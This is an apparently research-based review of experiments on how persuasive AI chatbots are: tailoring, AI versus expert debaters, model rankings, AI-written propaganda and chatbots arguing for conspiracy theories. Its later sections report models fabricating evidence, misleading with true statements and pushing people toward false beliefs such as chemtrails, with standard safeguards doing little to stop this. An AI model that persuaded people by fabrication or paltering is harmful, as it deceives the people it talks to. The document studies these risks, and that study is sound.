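Many people worry that AI could tailor political messages to each voter, a practice known as microtargeting. This can help only if different people respond to different arguments. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) note in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that some researchers dispute that assumption, although most think microtargeting works.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and written explanation. In other versions, they trained the models or the reward model on personal data that also included age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95 percent interval, 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points. None of these methods added more than one point.

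In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also compared customised messages with a generic one, in two studies of controversial US issues. Neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive. The result for interactive messages seems to conflict with the advantage of chat in the UK experiments.

Sample size may explain part of the disagreement. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference δ between two groups, at the usual .05 threshold, a study needs roughly this many people in each:

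*n* ≈ 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the answers. If it were 20 points (an illustrative value) after adjusting for first ratings, a study would need about 34,000 people per group to detect a difference of 0.43 points, and about 700 per group to detect a 3-point advantage of chat over a static message. Most studies would therefore miss a benefit of tailoring as small as the one in the UK, and a small study could also miss the benefit of conversation.

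The studies also tested different kinds of tailoring. Even without personal data, the UK chatbots could respond to whatever the participant wrote. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told one version of the chatbot to give generic arguments whatever its partner said. With that version, the gap between the rival chatbots was 1.6 points smaller than with the standard version, but the interval, from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 larger, is too wide to show whether responding to people's own concerns matters. The UK result is precise, but it measures only the effect of giving the chatbot personal data in advance.

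### Debaters, canvassers and the speed of typing

If a chatbot persuades by supplying many claims quickly, it should have an advantage over even very skilled people who have to type. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In their first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

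The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points further. The AI models also beat professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm by 5.9 points and ordinary online workers by 8.2.

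The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see how far each of their past conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. After eight hours of this coaching, the debaters made about 54 percent more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

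The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95 percent interval, −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Because the researchers assigned this limit at random, the result is better evidence that volume matters than the earlier correlations are. But the limit changed length and speed together, and shorter replies also leave less room to explain a claim or answer an objection.

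The AI and the human canvassers competed over text chat, the medium that suits the AI best. Canvassers usually rely on voice and presence, and in these experiments they couldn't paste prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. The results are therefore weak evidence of how persuasive canvassers would be on a doorstep.

A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassing firm had raised money for years. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI was told to explain what a donation achieves, so facts can prompt small donations as well as change attitudes.

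In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again. Among respondents from the first three experiments, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent interval, 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the original one.

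### Which models persuade most?

The advantage of facts does not hold for every model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two US experiments with 19,145 people. The chatbots argued about raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college tuition. The researchers measured how much each chatbot raised the share of people taking its side.

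In the first experiment, in August 2025, chatbots arguing for the tuition policy raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a 30–60 second video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. This suggests that a campaign could gain more from getting someone into a chat than from showing them an advert, though getting people to take part in a seven-turn chat would be much harder. The chats were also interactive and typically contained over 600 words from the model, so the result doesn't show that AI arguments are better than human ones.

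The second experiment, in November 2025, tested Grok 4 again alongside three newer models. Half of the chatbots had a plain instruction to persuade, and half had the information instruction from the UK experiments.

| Model | Both instructions | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
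| Gemini 3 (Google) | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The models' ranking varied with the instruction and the issue, although Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude models are generally the most persuasive and Grok consistently the least. In the second experiment, GPT-5 had the largest effect with the plain instruction, and Claude's overall lead came from its results with the information instruction. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 scored slightly below Grok 4 on the minimum wage.

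The information instruction gave no overall advantage in either experiment. The gains for Claude and Grok were small compared with their uncertainty, particularly in the first experiment, where neither exceeded one percentage point. The loss for OpenAI's models is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments. GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points, and GPT-5's fell by almost half.

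To look for a reason, the researchers had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone contact a representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often under the plain instruction. But a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action once someone has started to agree, so the persuasion may have led to the call to action rather than the reverse. The researchers also caution against treating the association as causal.

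These results show that telling a model to use facts does not reliably make it more persuasive. They don't refute the evidence on the volume of claims, because Chen and colleagues varied an instruction and rated the use of evidence instead of counting claims.

### Does falsehood do the persuading?

Models that made more claims also tended to make less accurate ones. In the 2025 UK experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 percent of the time with the information instruction and 78 percent with the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell with the information instruction, from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The reward model made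 the open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

It is tempting to conclude that the models persuaded people by misleading them. The information instruction, however, changed the number of claims as well as their accuracy. With it, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Taking 25 and 10 as round figures:

25 × 0.62 ≈ 16 accurate claims and 9 inaccurate ones

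10 × 0.78 ≈ 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones

People who received the information version therefore saw roughly twice as many true claims and several times as many false ones. Either the true claims or the false ones could have changed their minds. The false claims could also be a side effect of having to produce so many claims, if the model runs out of ones it can support.

To test the effect of falsehood more directly, the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information and compared it with the same model under the ordinary information instruction. The model told to fabricate was 0.7 points less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against the idea that lying helps persuasion, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points.

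The debater study supports the same interpretation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. If only accurate claims persuaded people, their number should have explained at least as much of the variation as the total did. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly associated with persuasion. Participants seemed unable to tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied.

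The election experiments offer another check on whether accuracy affects persuasion, because in all three countries the chatbot for the right-leaning candidate made less accurate statements than its rival. On a 100-point accuracy scale, the gap was about 22 points in the United States and, for the standard versions of the chatbots, about 2 in Canada and 6 in Poland. Yet the less accurate chatbots in Canada and Poland persuaded people about as much as their rivals did.

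Lin and colleagues had an AI model from Perplexity, a search company, rate the accuracy of whole passages, and its explanations show that it sometimes lowered scores for one-sidedness as well as error. It gave a pro-Trump passage on school choice 20 out of 100, partly for leaving out critics' objections, and gave a pro-Harris passage 0, calling it subjective and heavily biased. The model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a separate set of news articles, and a politically balanced group of 801 people tended to agree with its ratings on a sample of the campaign statements. Twelve other models also produced less accurate opening messages for Trump than for Harris. The direction of the US accuracy gap is therefore well supported, but its size partly reflects how the rater scored one-sided arguments.

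None of this evidence shows that false claims persuade better than true ones. Falsehood could still help indirectly, since a model that can invent evidence never runs out of claims. Testing this requires instructing the model to use only accurate claims, as Costello and colleagues did in their experiments on conspiracy theories.

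## False claims in written text

Researchers can fix the claims in a written text in advance and show the same text to a whole group. In a chat, every participant gets a different set of claims, so it is hard to tell whether the false ones persuaded people. Several early experiments on AI and falsehood used written text, with models that are now several generations old.

### Misinformation, disinformation and propaganda

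*The Dual Nature of AI in Information Dissemination* defines misinformation as false or misleading information that people share without knowing it is inaccurate, and disinformation as false or misleading information that someone creates or spreads on purpose. The same sentence can be disinformation when a government agency posts it and misinformation when a reader who believes it passes it on. Usage varies, and Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, use "disinformation" for both. The difference hardly matters for experiments on readers, who see only the text.

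Propaganda is material produced to advance a political cause or a state's interests. It can contain true statements, as the website DC Weekly shows. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied this site in *Generative propaganda*. It posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it mostly copied stories word for word from other outlets. Its operators then began using GPT-3 to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News. The new versions kept the facts, people and quotations of the originals but added a slant. Some of the instructions leaked into the published articles, and one such note mentions "a cynical tone when discussing the US government, NATO, or US politicians".

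These rewritten stories might contain few factual errors, but they made the site look like a real newspaper. That made its invented stories more believable, such as a report that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. After switching to GPT-3, the site published about 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier months before the switch. In a survey experiment, Wack and colleagues found that the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

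### Recognising a false tweet

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reviews the early research, much of which tested whether AI-written text seemed credible. Spitale and colleagues tested this with tweets on 11 topics that attract false claims, including vaccine safety, the flat Earth and homeopathy for cancer. For each topic they collected five true and five false tweets by Twitter users, and five of each by GPT-3, for a total of 220. They recruited 697 people through Facebook adverts and showed each person one tweet per topic. Participants judged whether each tweet was accurate and whether a person or an AI had written it.

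| Tweets | Judged correctly, human-written | Judged correctly, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 72% | 84% |
| False | 92% | 89% |

The researchers concluded that GPT-3 both informs and disinforms better than people do. Readers accepted 11 percent of GPT-3's false tweets and 8 percent of the human ones, a gap of only three percentage points, though statistically significant (*p* = .003). They also accepted more of GPT-3's true tweets, so they seem to have found its writing more believable whether or not it was true. The researchers suggest that it was easier to read.

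Another possible explanation is that GPT-3's tweets contained more plausible falsehoods, since the two sets were matched by topic but not by claim. The researchers also filtered GPT-3's output, discarding the 22 of 102 cases where they asked for disinformation and it didn't produce any. The human tweets came from ordinary users, so the quiz doesn't show how GPT-3 compares with a professional propagandist.

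The quiz measured whether readers recognised falsehood, not whether their beliefs changed. It did not record their opinions before they read the tweets, and there was no control group that saw no tweets. Someone who marks a flat-Earth tweet as false almost certainly knew already that the Earth is round, while someone who marks it as accurate may have believed in a flat Earth for years. Participants also knew that they were supposed to look for disinformation and would get a score at the end, which probably made them more careful than they would be while scrolling through social media.

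Two later studies suggest that AI authorship has little effect on credibility. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) showed about 26,000 people in 27 European countries real and fake news items on the war in Ukraine. GPT-4o wrote half of the items from the same headlines as the human versions and added its own image to each. Readers rated how real the items seemed on a four-point scale. Real news averaged 2.60 and fake news 2.15, while AI-generated items averaged 2.40 and human ones 2.34. Readers rated fake items as mostly or completely real 34 percent of the time. As in the tweet quiz, we can't tell from these ratings how many of those readers already held the false belief.

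Song, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, varied the stance of the text as well as its author. In June 2023, they showed 1,601 people in Spain and the UK short articles about three false stories, one of which was that COVID-19 vaccines had created a new blood type. ChatGPT wrote half of the articles and people wrote the rest. Each article supported the story, opposed it or stayed neutral. Stance affected how credible readers found the articles. Authorship had no significant effect overall, though it mattered for some combinations of story and stance. The effect of stance on credibility ratings does not show an effect on belief, because a reader who thinks the blood-type story is absurd may well give a high rating to an article attacking it.

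### Agreeing with the propagandist

Goldstein and colleagues came closer to measuring persuasion, because they asked people whether they agreed with a claim instead of whether they trusted a text. They took six articles of 151 to 308 words from covert campaigns that journalists or researchers had linked to Iran or Russia. The main claim of one article was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, and that of another was that the US had faked reports of a Syrian chemical attack to justify bombing an air base.

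For each of six topics, the researchers gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the original article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as models of style and length. They kept three outputs per topic, 18 in all. In December 2021, 8,221 US adults each rated the main claims of four topics without reading anything about them, which provided the control data. Each participant then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated those claims.

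| What people had read | Agreed with the main claim | Gain over no article, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% | |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 |
| GPT-3, all outputs | 43.5% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 |
| GPT-3, edited prompt | 46.4% | 22.0 |
| GPT-3, edited prompt and best of three outputs | 52.7% | 28.3 |

With a little human help, the generated articles were about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of the 18 articles never made the intended claim, and after the researchers dropped them, the difference from the originals was no longer statistically significant. Editing the prompt had a similar effect. The researchers stated the main claim in plain English and corrected the language of the example articles, as a fluent speaker working for a propagandist might.

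The 52.7 percent figure warrants more caution because the researchers picked the best-performing output on each topic using the same survey answers they then reported. This favours articles that did well by luck. If each article had 400 readers (an illustrative number), its agreement rate would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the highest rate among three equally persuasive articles would be about 2 points too high on average. The original articles were not selected this way, so part of the 5.3-point lead over them is probably luck. A real propagandist could still gain from choosing among outputs, but would have to test them on readers first or be good at judging which ones would persuade.

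The experiment also shows that credibility ratings are a poor substitute for measuring belief. The original propaganda seemed trustworthy to 38.7 percent of readers, but 47.4 percent agreed with its main claim. At least some readers therefore agreed with the claim without finding the article trustworthy, although some of them would have agreed even if they hadn't read it.

The experiment doesn't show whether people agreed because the articles contained falsehoods, since no group read an accurate article. The researchers also describe several of the six claims as "either false or debatable", so not all were plainly false. Most Americans probably know little about medical supplies in Syria or who controls its oil, so a 200-word article may have been the only information a participant had. An equally confident but accurate article might have raised agreement with its own main claim just as much.

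### The same false claim in new words

Influence campaigns often post the same message from many accounts, a tactic known as copypasta. The repetition can help them because people tend to find a statement more believable after they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. But identical posts look coordinated, and readers may resist them. A language model can cheaply rewrite the message so that each copy looks like a different person's opinion.

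Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether paraphrasing posts with AI makes a campaign more effective. They collected repeated tweets from two 2020 campaigns. #StopTheSteal falsely alleged that the US presidential election was stolen, and #Plandemic falsely alleged that an elite had used COVID-19 for profit and power. GPT-3.5-turbo then paraphrased the tweets, with instructions to keep the meaning and length but change as many words as possible. The paraphrased posts had 44 percent more varied vocabulary than the repeated tweets and scored about 7 percent lower on a measure of similarity in meaning.

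The researchers randomly assigned 1,200 US adults to see copied posts, paraphrased posts or control posts. In the copied and paraphrased groups, seven of the ten posts about each campaign repeated its message. The claim is the same in both groups but the wording differs, so comparing them is a step towards testing wording separately from content. Neither Spitale and colleagues nor Goldstein and colleagues could do this, because their human and AI texts also differed in what they claimed or how they argued for it.

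On a six-point scale, people who saw the paraphrases believed the exact claim 0.11 points more than people who saw the copies. The 95 percent interval ran from −0.02 to 0.24, which is consistent with a small advantage or none. Neither kind of repetition significantly raised belief above the control group's level. This may be because participants took the survey in 2024, when many had already made up their minds about both campaigns. Average belief was low, at about 2.5 out of 6, and the illusory truth effect is strongest for statements that people are unsure about.

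Paraphrased posts had a larger estimated effect than copied posts on perceived consensus, meaning how widely participants thought other people accepted the false story (1.73 versus 1.20 on the researchers' measure). The abstract reports that paraphrased posts, "but not" copied ones, raised perceived consensus. Only the effect of the paraphrased posts was significantly different from zero, but the two effects were not significantly different from each other (*p* = .49), so the data don't support the difference that the abstract's wording suggests.

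Dash and colleagues also report that, compared with control posts, paraphrased posts increased belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats. They had not planned this analysis, and its *p*-value was .046. They looked for similar differences by party and familiarity on every outcome but reported only the significant ones, so some such result was likely to turn up by chance. The analysis also compares repetition with no repetition, so even a reliable difference wouldn't show an effect of wording.

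The paraphrases are also a limited test of wording, because the posts had to make the same point with synonyms, which ruled out most kinds of reframing. Some paraphrases still differed in tone from the originals. One original tweet about vaccines ended with "You have been warned!", while its paraphrases ended with friendlier phrases such as "Take care!". But participants saw a mixture of paraphrases, so the experiment compared variety with repetition rather than one wording with another.

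### Separating falsity from everything else

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, ran two experiments that come close to comparing slanted text with fabricated text. Both used ChatGPT articles in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The researchers asked ChatGPT for a one-sided case in the first article, and for misleading statements with invented experts, statistics and quotes in the second. Both articles increased agreement with the theory compared with a control text, whether the byline named a person or ChatGPT.

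With about 100 people per group, the test statistics for the ChatGPT byline imply standardised effects of about 0.64 for the one-sided article and 0.85 for the fabricated one. A gap of 0.2 between two experiments of this size could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that the fabrications made the article more persuasive. The gap could also reflect other differences, because the researchers built the fabricated article from the seven statements that test readers had found most persuasive out of 20, and they used a different control text. The one-sided article does show that a text can shift opinion even when the prompt doesn't ask for invented evidence.

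Few randomised experiments have tested static text containing false claims written by any language model, and none of those described here used a model newer than GPT-4o, released in 2024. Research on later models has mostly studied conversations.

Of the three main designs, only the tweet quiz compared true statements with false ones. Readers' verdicts in the quiz can be attributed partly to falsity, but the quiz provides no evidence about changes in belief. In the propaganda experiment, reading an article caused a large rise in agreement, but the design cannot isolate the effect of any one feature, such as the article's false claims, its slant or the novelty of its subject. In the paraphrasing experiment, both campaign groups saw the same false claims, so only the wording could cause a difference between them.

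Isolating the effect of falsity would require comparing two articles that argue for the same conclusion at the same length and in the same tone, one accurate and one inaccurate. Such pairs are hard to write because a propagandist usually invents a statistic when no real one supports the point as well, so replacing it with a real one would also weaken the argument.

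## False claims in conversation

Costello and colleagues avoided the problem of writing matched articles by varying a chatbot's instructions. They told the chatbot to argue either that a conspiracy theory was true ("bunking") or that it was false ("debunking"). In one experiment, they also told it to use only accurate claims. Comparing this experiment with the others gives an estimate of how much more persuasive a chatbot is when it is allowed to make false claims.

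Researchers tested whether a model could talk people out of conspiracy theories (debunking) before they tested whether it could talk people into them (bunking). In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo talk with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, and their belief fell by about 20 percent. That result left open whether the model succeeded because it was arguing for the truth or because it can argue well for anything. If people can spot weak or invented evidence, bunking should work less well than debunking. If they can't check claims during a chat, bunking could work as well or better.

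### Bunking and debunking undecided people

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) later ran four experiments on 3,996 American adults. The January version of their paper, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reported the first three, and the July version added the fourth and revised some of the figures.

Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. This explanation became the first message of the chat, so the model could respond to the person's own reasons. Participants sent four or five messages on average, and a typical chat in the first three experiments lasted five to six minutes. An AI model with web search fact-checked the theories and rated 91 percent false and 2 percent true, so bunking nearly always meant arguing for something untrue.

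The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. The instructions in both allowed the model to make up evidence. The third used standard GPT-4o with a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade using only accurate claims.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Bunking: rise in belief (95% interval) | Debunking: fall in belief (95% interval) | False claims when bunking | False claims when debunking |
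|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | 12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | 11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | 12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, truth constraint | 818 | 4.6 (2.5 to 6.6) | 11.0 (8.7 to 13.3) | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The safeguards on standard GPT-4o did almost nothing to prevent bunking. The model argued for the theory in 97 percent of the chats where it was told to, the same share as the version without safeguards. One participant in the second experiment began 49 percent confident that the government controls behaviour with chemtrails, supposed chemicals in the trails behind aircraft. GPT-4o agreed and supplied fabricated evidence, and the participant finished the chat 99 percent confident.

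Neither of the first two experiments showed that the model was more persuasive on average when it argued for the truth. In the first, bunking moved belief 1.5 points more than debunking, with an interval from 1.0 points less to 4.0 points more. In the second, bunking moved belief 1.0 points less, with an interval from 3.6 points less to 1.7 points more. These intervals are narrow enough to be evidence against a large advantage for either side, at least among undecided people talking to this model.

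Large changes were more common with debunking and small changes with bunking, a difference the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7 percent of the bunking group. Costello and colleagues suggest that bunking convinced many people that their theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon theirs.

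Part of this difference could come from the scale. Someone who starts above 60 can't rise by 40 points, and someone who starts below 40 can't fall by 40. The average starting rating was 55, so more people had room for a large fall than for a large rise. If the ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11.4, about 67 percent of people could have risen that far and about 90 percent could have fallen that far. Dividing the 7 and 16 percent by those shares gives roughly 10 and 18 percent, which would still leave a difference, though a smaller one. The fourth experiment also found more very large shifts under debunking.

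### What the correction could undo

Before participants in the bunking group left, the researchers told them that the AI might have used false information. A new copy of GPT-4o then read the whole conversation and, in a second chat, rebutted the false claims in it. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points from its level after the bunking chat and ended 5.8 points below its level before that chat. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99 percent confident about chemtrails ended at 10 percent.

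People misled by a chatbot can therefore change their minds back. But the conditions for correction were unusually good. The corrections came within minutes, reached everyone who finished the experiment and addressed the exact claims each person had seen. Someone who hears a falsehood from a chatbot outside an experiment may get a general correction weeks later or none at all. The experiments also can't show how long the effect of bunking would last without a correction, because the researchers left no group uncorrected.

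People who were bunked and then corrected ended 5.8 points below their starting belief, so by that measure the correction removed the whole effect. But people who were only debunked ended 12.1 points below theirs, so some of the effect may have remained. The gap could also be due to the correcting model's narrower task, which was to rebut particular claims rather than argue against the theory in general.

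### Two ways the truth constraint worked

In the third experiment, the instructions no longer allowed the model to invent evidence. They required it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. To see whether it obeyed, the researchers used an AI model from Perplexity, which scored 95,707 claims across the first three experiments from 0 (false) to 100 (true). They counted claims scoring below 40 as false. The average score of the bunking claims rose from 67.5 with standard GPT-4o to 85.6 with the truth constraint, so the model could evidently tell, to a useful degree, which of its claims were true.

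The constraint cut the effect of bunking from 11.9 points to 4.55 and left debunking at about 11. The researchers compared people from separate experiments rather than assigning the constraint at random, and participants averaged 48 years old in the third experiment, compared with 59 in the first two. A difference between the samples probably doesn't explain the drop, because debunking worked about as well in all three experiments and age had no reliable link with how much people changed their views. The comparison of bunking with debunking within the third experiment was randomised and shows a clear advantage for debunking.

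The January abstract describes all three experiments as preregistered, meaning the researchers had published their plans before collecting data. The July version corrects this and labels every result of the third experiment exploratory, although that experiment followed the plan registered for the second.

The smaller effect of bunking has two parts. In 14.8 percent of the chats, the model didn't argue for the theory at all. It seldom had to refuse outright to fail at the task: it often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these chats, pulling down the average for the whole group. The average for the other 85.2 percent, here called *x*, follows from the overall figure:

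0.852 × *x* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55, so *x* ≈ 7.8

When the model did argue for the theory, belief therefore rose by about 7.8 points. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that compliant chats kept 64 percent of the effect seen with standard GPT-4o. The constraint reduced the overall effect by about 7.4 points, of which roughly 4.1 came from weaker persuasion (11.9 to 7.8) and 3.3 from the model not complying (7.8 to 4.55). Costello and colleagues write that the constraint worked "largely" through non-compliance, but these figures suggest a fairly even split.

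The compliant chats are not a random selection, because GPT-4o could probably argue honestly most easily for theories that have some real evidence behind them. To allow for this, the researchers compared compliant bunking chats with debunking chats in which the model would have complied if asked to bunk. Bunking was still 3.1 points weaker, but the interval ran from 0.1 to 6.1, so this is weak evidence that truth has an advantage when a constrained model does try to promote a theory.

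If listeners can't tell accurate claims from false ones, accurate claims may be less persuasive because a model limited to real evidence often has nothing that directly supports a false theory. It might have to cite an old scandal that resembles the alleged plot, whereas a model that can lie could invent a leaked memo in which the plotters confess. The number of substantive claims is a less likely explanation, since it averaged 12.6 per chat in the second experiment and 12.0 in the third.

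The instruction may also have made the model argue less forcefully. In the second experiment, the most accurate quarter of bunking chats raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average chat. In the third, the most accurate quarter raised it by only 5.1 points. If only the falsity of the claims mattered, these figures should be closer, although the chats in the third experiment may also have been more accurate. An experiment that varied accuracy while holding the model's confidence constant could distinguish between the explanations.

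### Misleading people with true statements

Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are each true. A model could argue for chemtrails, for example, by saying that governments have paid for planes to seed clouds and that airliners leave white trails that can last for hours. Both are true, but together they suggest a secret spraying programme to anyone who doesn't know the trails are mostly ice.

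Costello and colleagues think the truth-constrained model paltered, or misled people with true statements, because its claims were mostly accurate but it still raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. It could have done this by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context or placing true claims side by side so that they implied a false conclusion. A fact-checker who takes claims one at a time would miss much of this.

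The evidence for paltering is indirect, however. The researchers infer it from the accuracy scores and the rise in belief, and they don't report a count of misleading omissions. Also, 5.9 percent of the checked bunking claims were false, which is roughly 0.7 false claims per chat at about 12 claims each. If the errors were spread at random, about half of the chats would contain at least one (1 − 0.941<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.52). The 4.55-point rise therefore can't be attributed to true statements alone. The strong effect of the most accurate chats in the first two experiments suggests that bunking can work without many false claims, but those chats may have been accurate because their theories had more truth in them.

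### Four newer models, one of which mostly declined

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, replaced GPT-4o with four leading models from early 2026. All had their makers' normal safeguards, and the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when told to bunk (95% interval) | Chats in which it argued for the theory | False claims when told to bunk |
|---|---|---|---|
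| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | +23.2 (19.9 to 26.4) | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | +20.9 (17.2 to 24.5) | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +16.1 (11.1 to 21.2) | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | −14.0 (−17.4 to −10.6) | 21% | 3.6% |

Costello and colleagues describe the effects of Claude, Gemini and Grok as broadly similar to those of GPT-4o, but Claude's is almost double GPT-4o's 11.9 points. The newer models may argue better, but they also wrote about twice as much, averaging 2,580 words per conversation compared with about 1,250 for standard GPT-4o. As in the earlier experiments, neither bunking nor debunking was consistently more persuasive. Claude moved people further when bunking (23.2 points against 17.1), and Gemini moved them further when debunking (25.3 against 16.1).

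Claude made far fewer false claims than Gemini or Grok and still had the largest persuasive effect. Three models that differ in many other ways are too few to establish a general rule, but this result doesn't support the idea that a model persuades better when it makes more false claims.

GPT-5.2 mostly didn't follow the same instructions. It argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the chats and refused in another 15.6 percent. Anyone who used it this way to spread a conspiracy theory would on average have reduced belief in it. This resistance matters more for safety than the truth constraint does, because it protects people even when a propagandist writes the instructions and leaves the constraint out. The experiment used only one style of instruction, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5.2 would resist a determined attempt to bypass its safeguards.

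### Why posts moved less than beliefs

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Five language models judged whether each post favoured or opposed the theory. The researchers counted someone as willing to promote the theory if their post favoured it and their rating was above 50.

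Debunking changed what people were willing to post more than bunking did. After debunking, the share willing to post in favour of their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. After bunking, the share willing to post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and about 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, that share fell by 20.8 points.

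Belief alone can't explain this difference, because bunking and debunking moved belief by similar amounts in compliant chats. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public than in private, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. A person whose belief rises from 50 to 70 still has real doubts and may not want to endorse the claim publicly. Someone whose belief falls from 50 to 30 is just as unsure, but can avoid the risk by not posting, or can post a sceptical comment that few people will hold against them.

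Debunking had the same advantage in posts among people whose private belief hadn't moved towards the AI's side, which supports this explanation. A chat can apparently make people more cautious about sharing a theory without making them believe it less. But the experiment didn't measure whether participants worried about their reputation, and nobody actually posted anything.

Debunking's advantage over bunking depends heavily on which chats are included. The paper reports that debunking shifted posts 28 times as much as bunking across all chats. Much of that gap comes from GPT-5.2, whose "bunking" chats pushed posts the other way and cancelled most of the other models' effect. Among chats in which the models followed instructions, the ratio was about three.

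### Who moved, and what they thought of the chatbot

Across all four experiments combined, the gap between bunking and debunking ranged from 17.5 points among the least movable quarter of people to 39.1 among the most movable quarter. Of the personal characteristics the researchers examined, trust in AI was the strongest predictor of how far people moved, and people with more trust moved further in both directions. Frequent users of AI moved less. Political views, religiosity and age did not reliably predict the size of the gap. The gap also varied by theory. It was 38.7 points for the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for the claim of a cover-up at Area 51, a US military base.

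Participants rated the chatbot at least as favourably when it misled them. In the first experiment, the bunking group rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking group did (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale) and found it more informative and more collaborative. Both groups rated it about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and 0.37 after debunking. Bunking may have seemed friendlier because participants had picked theories they half believed, so a chatbot that supported the theory also supported their judgement.

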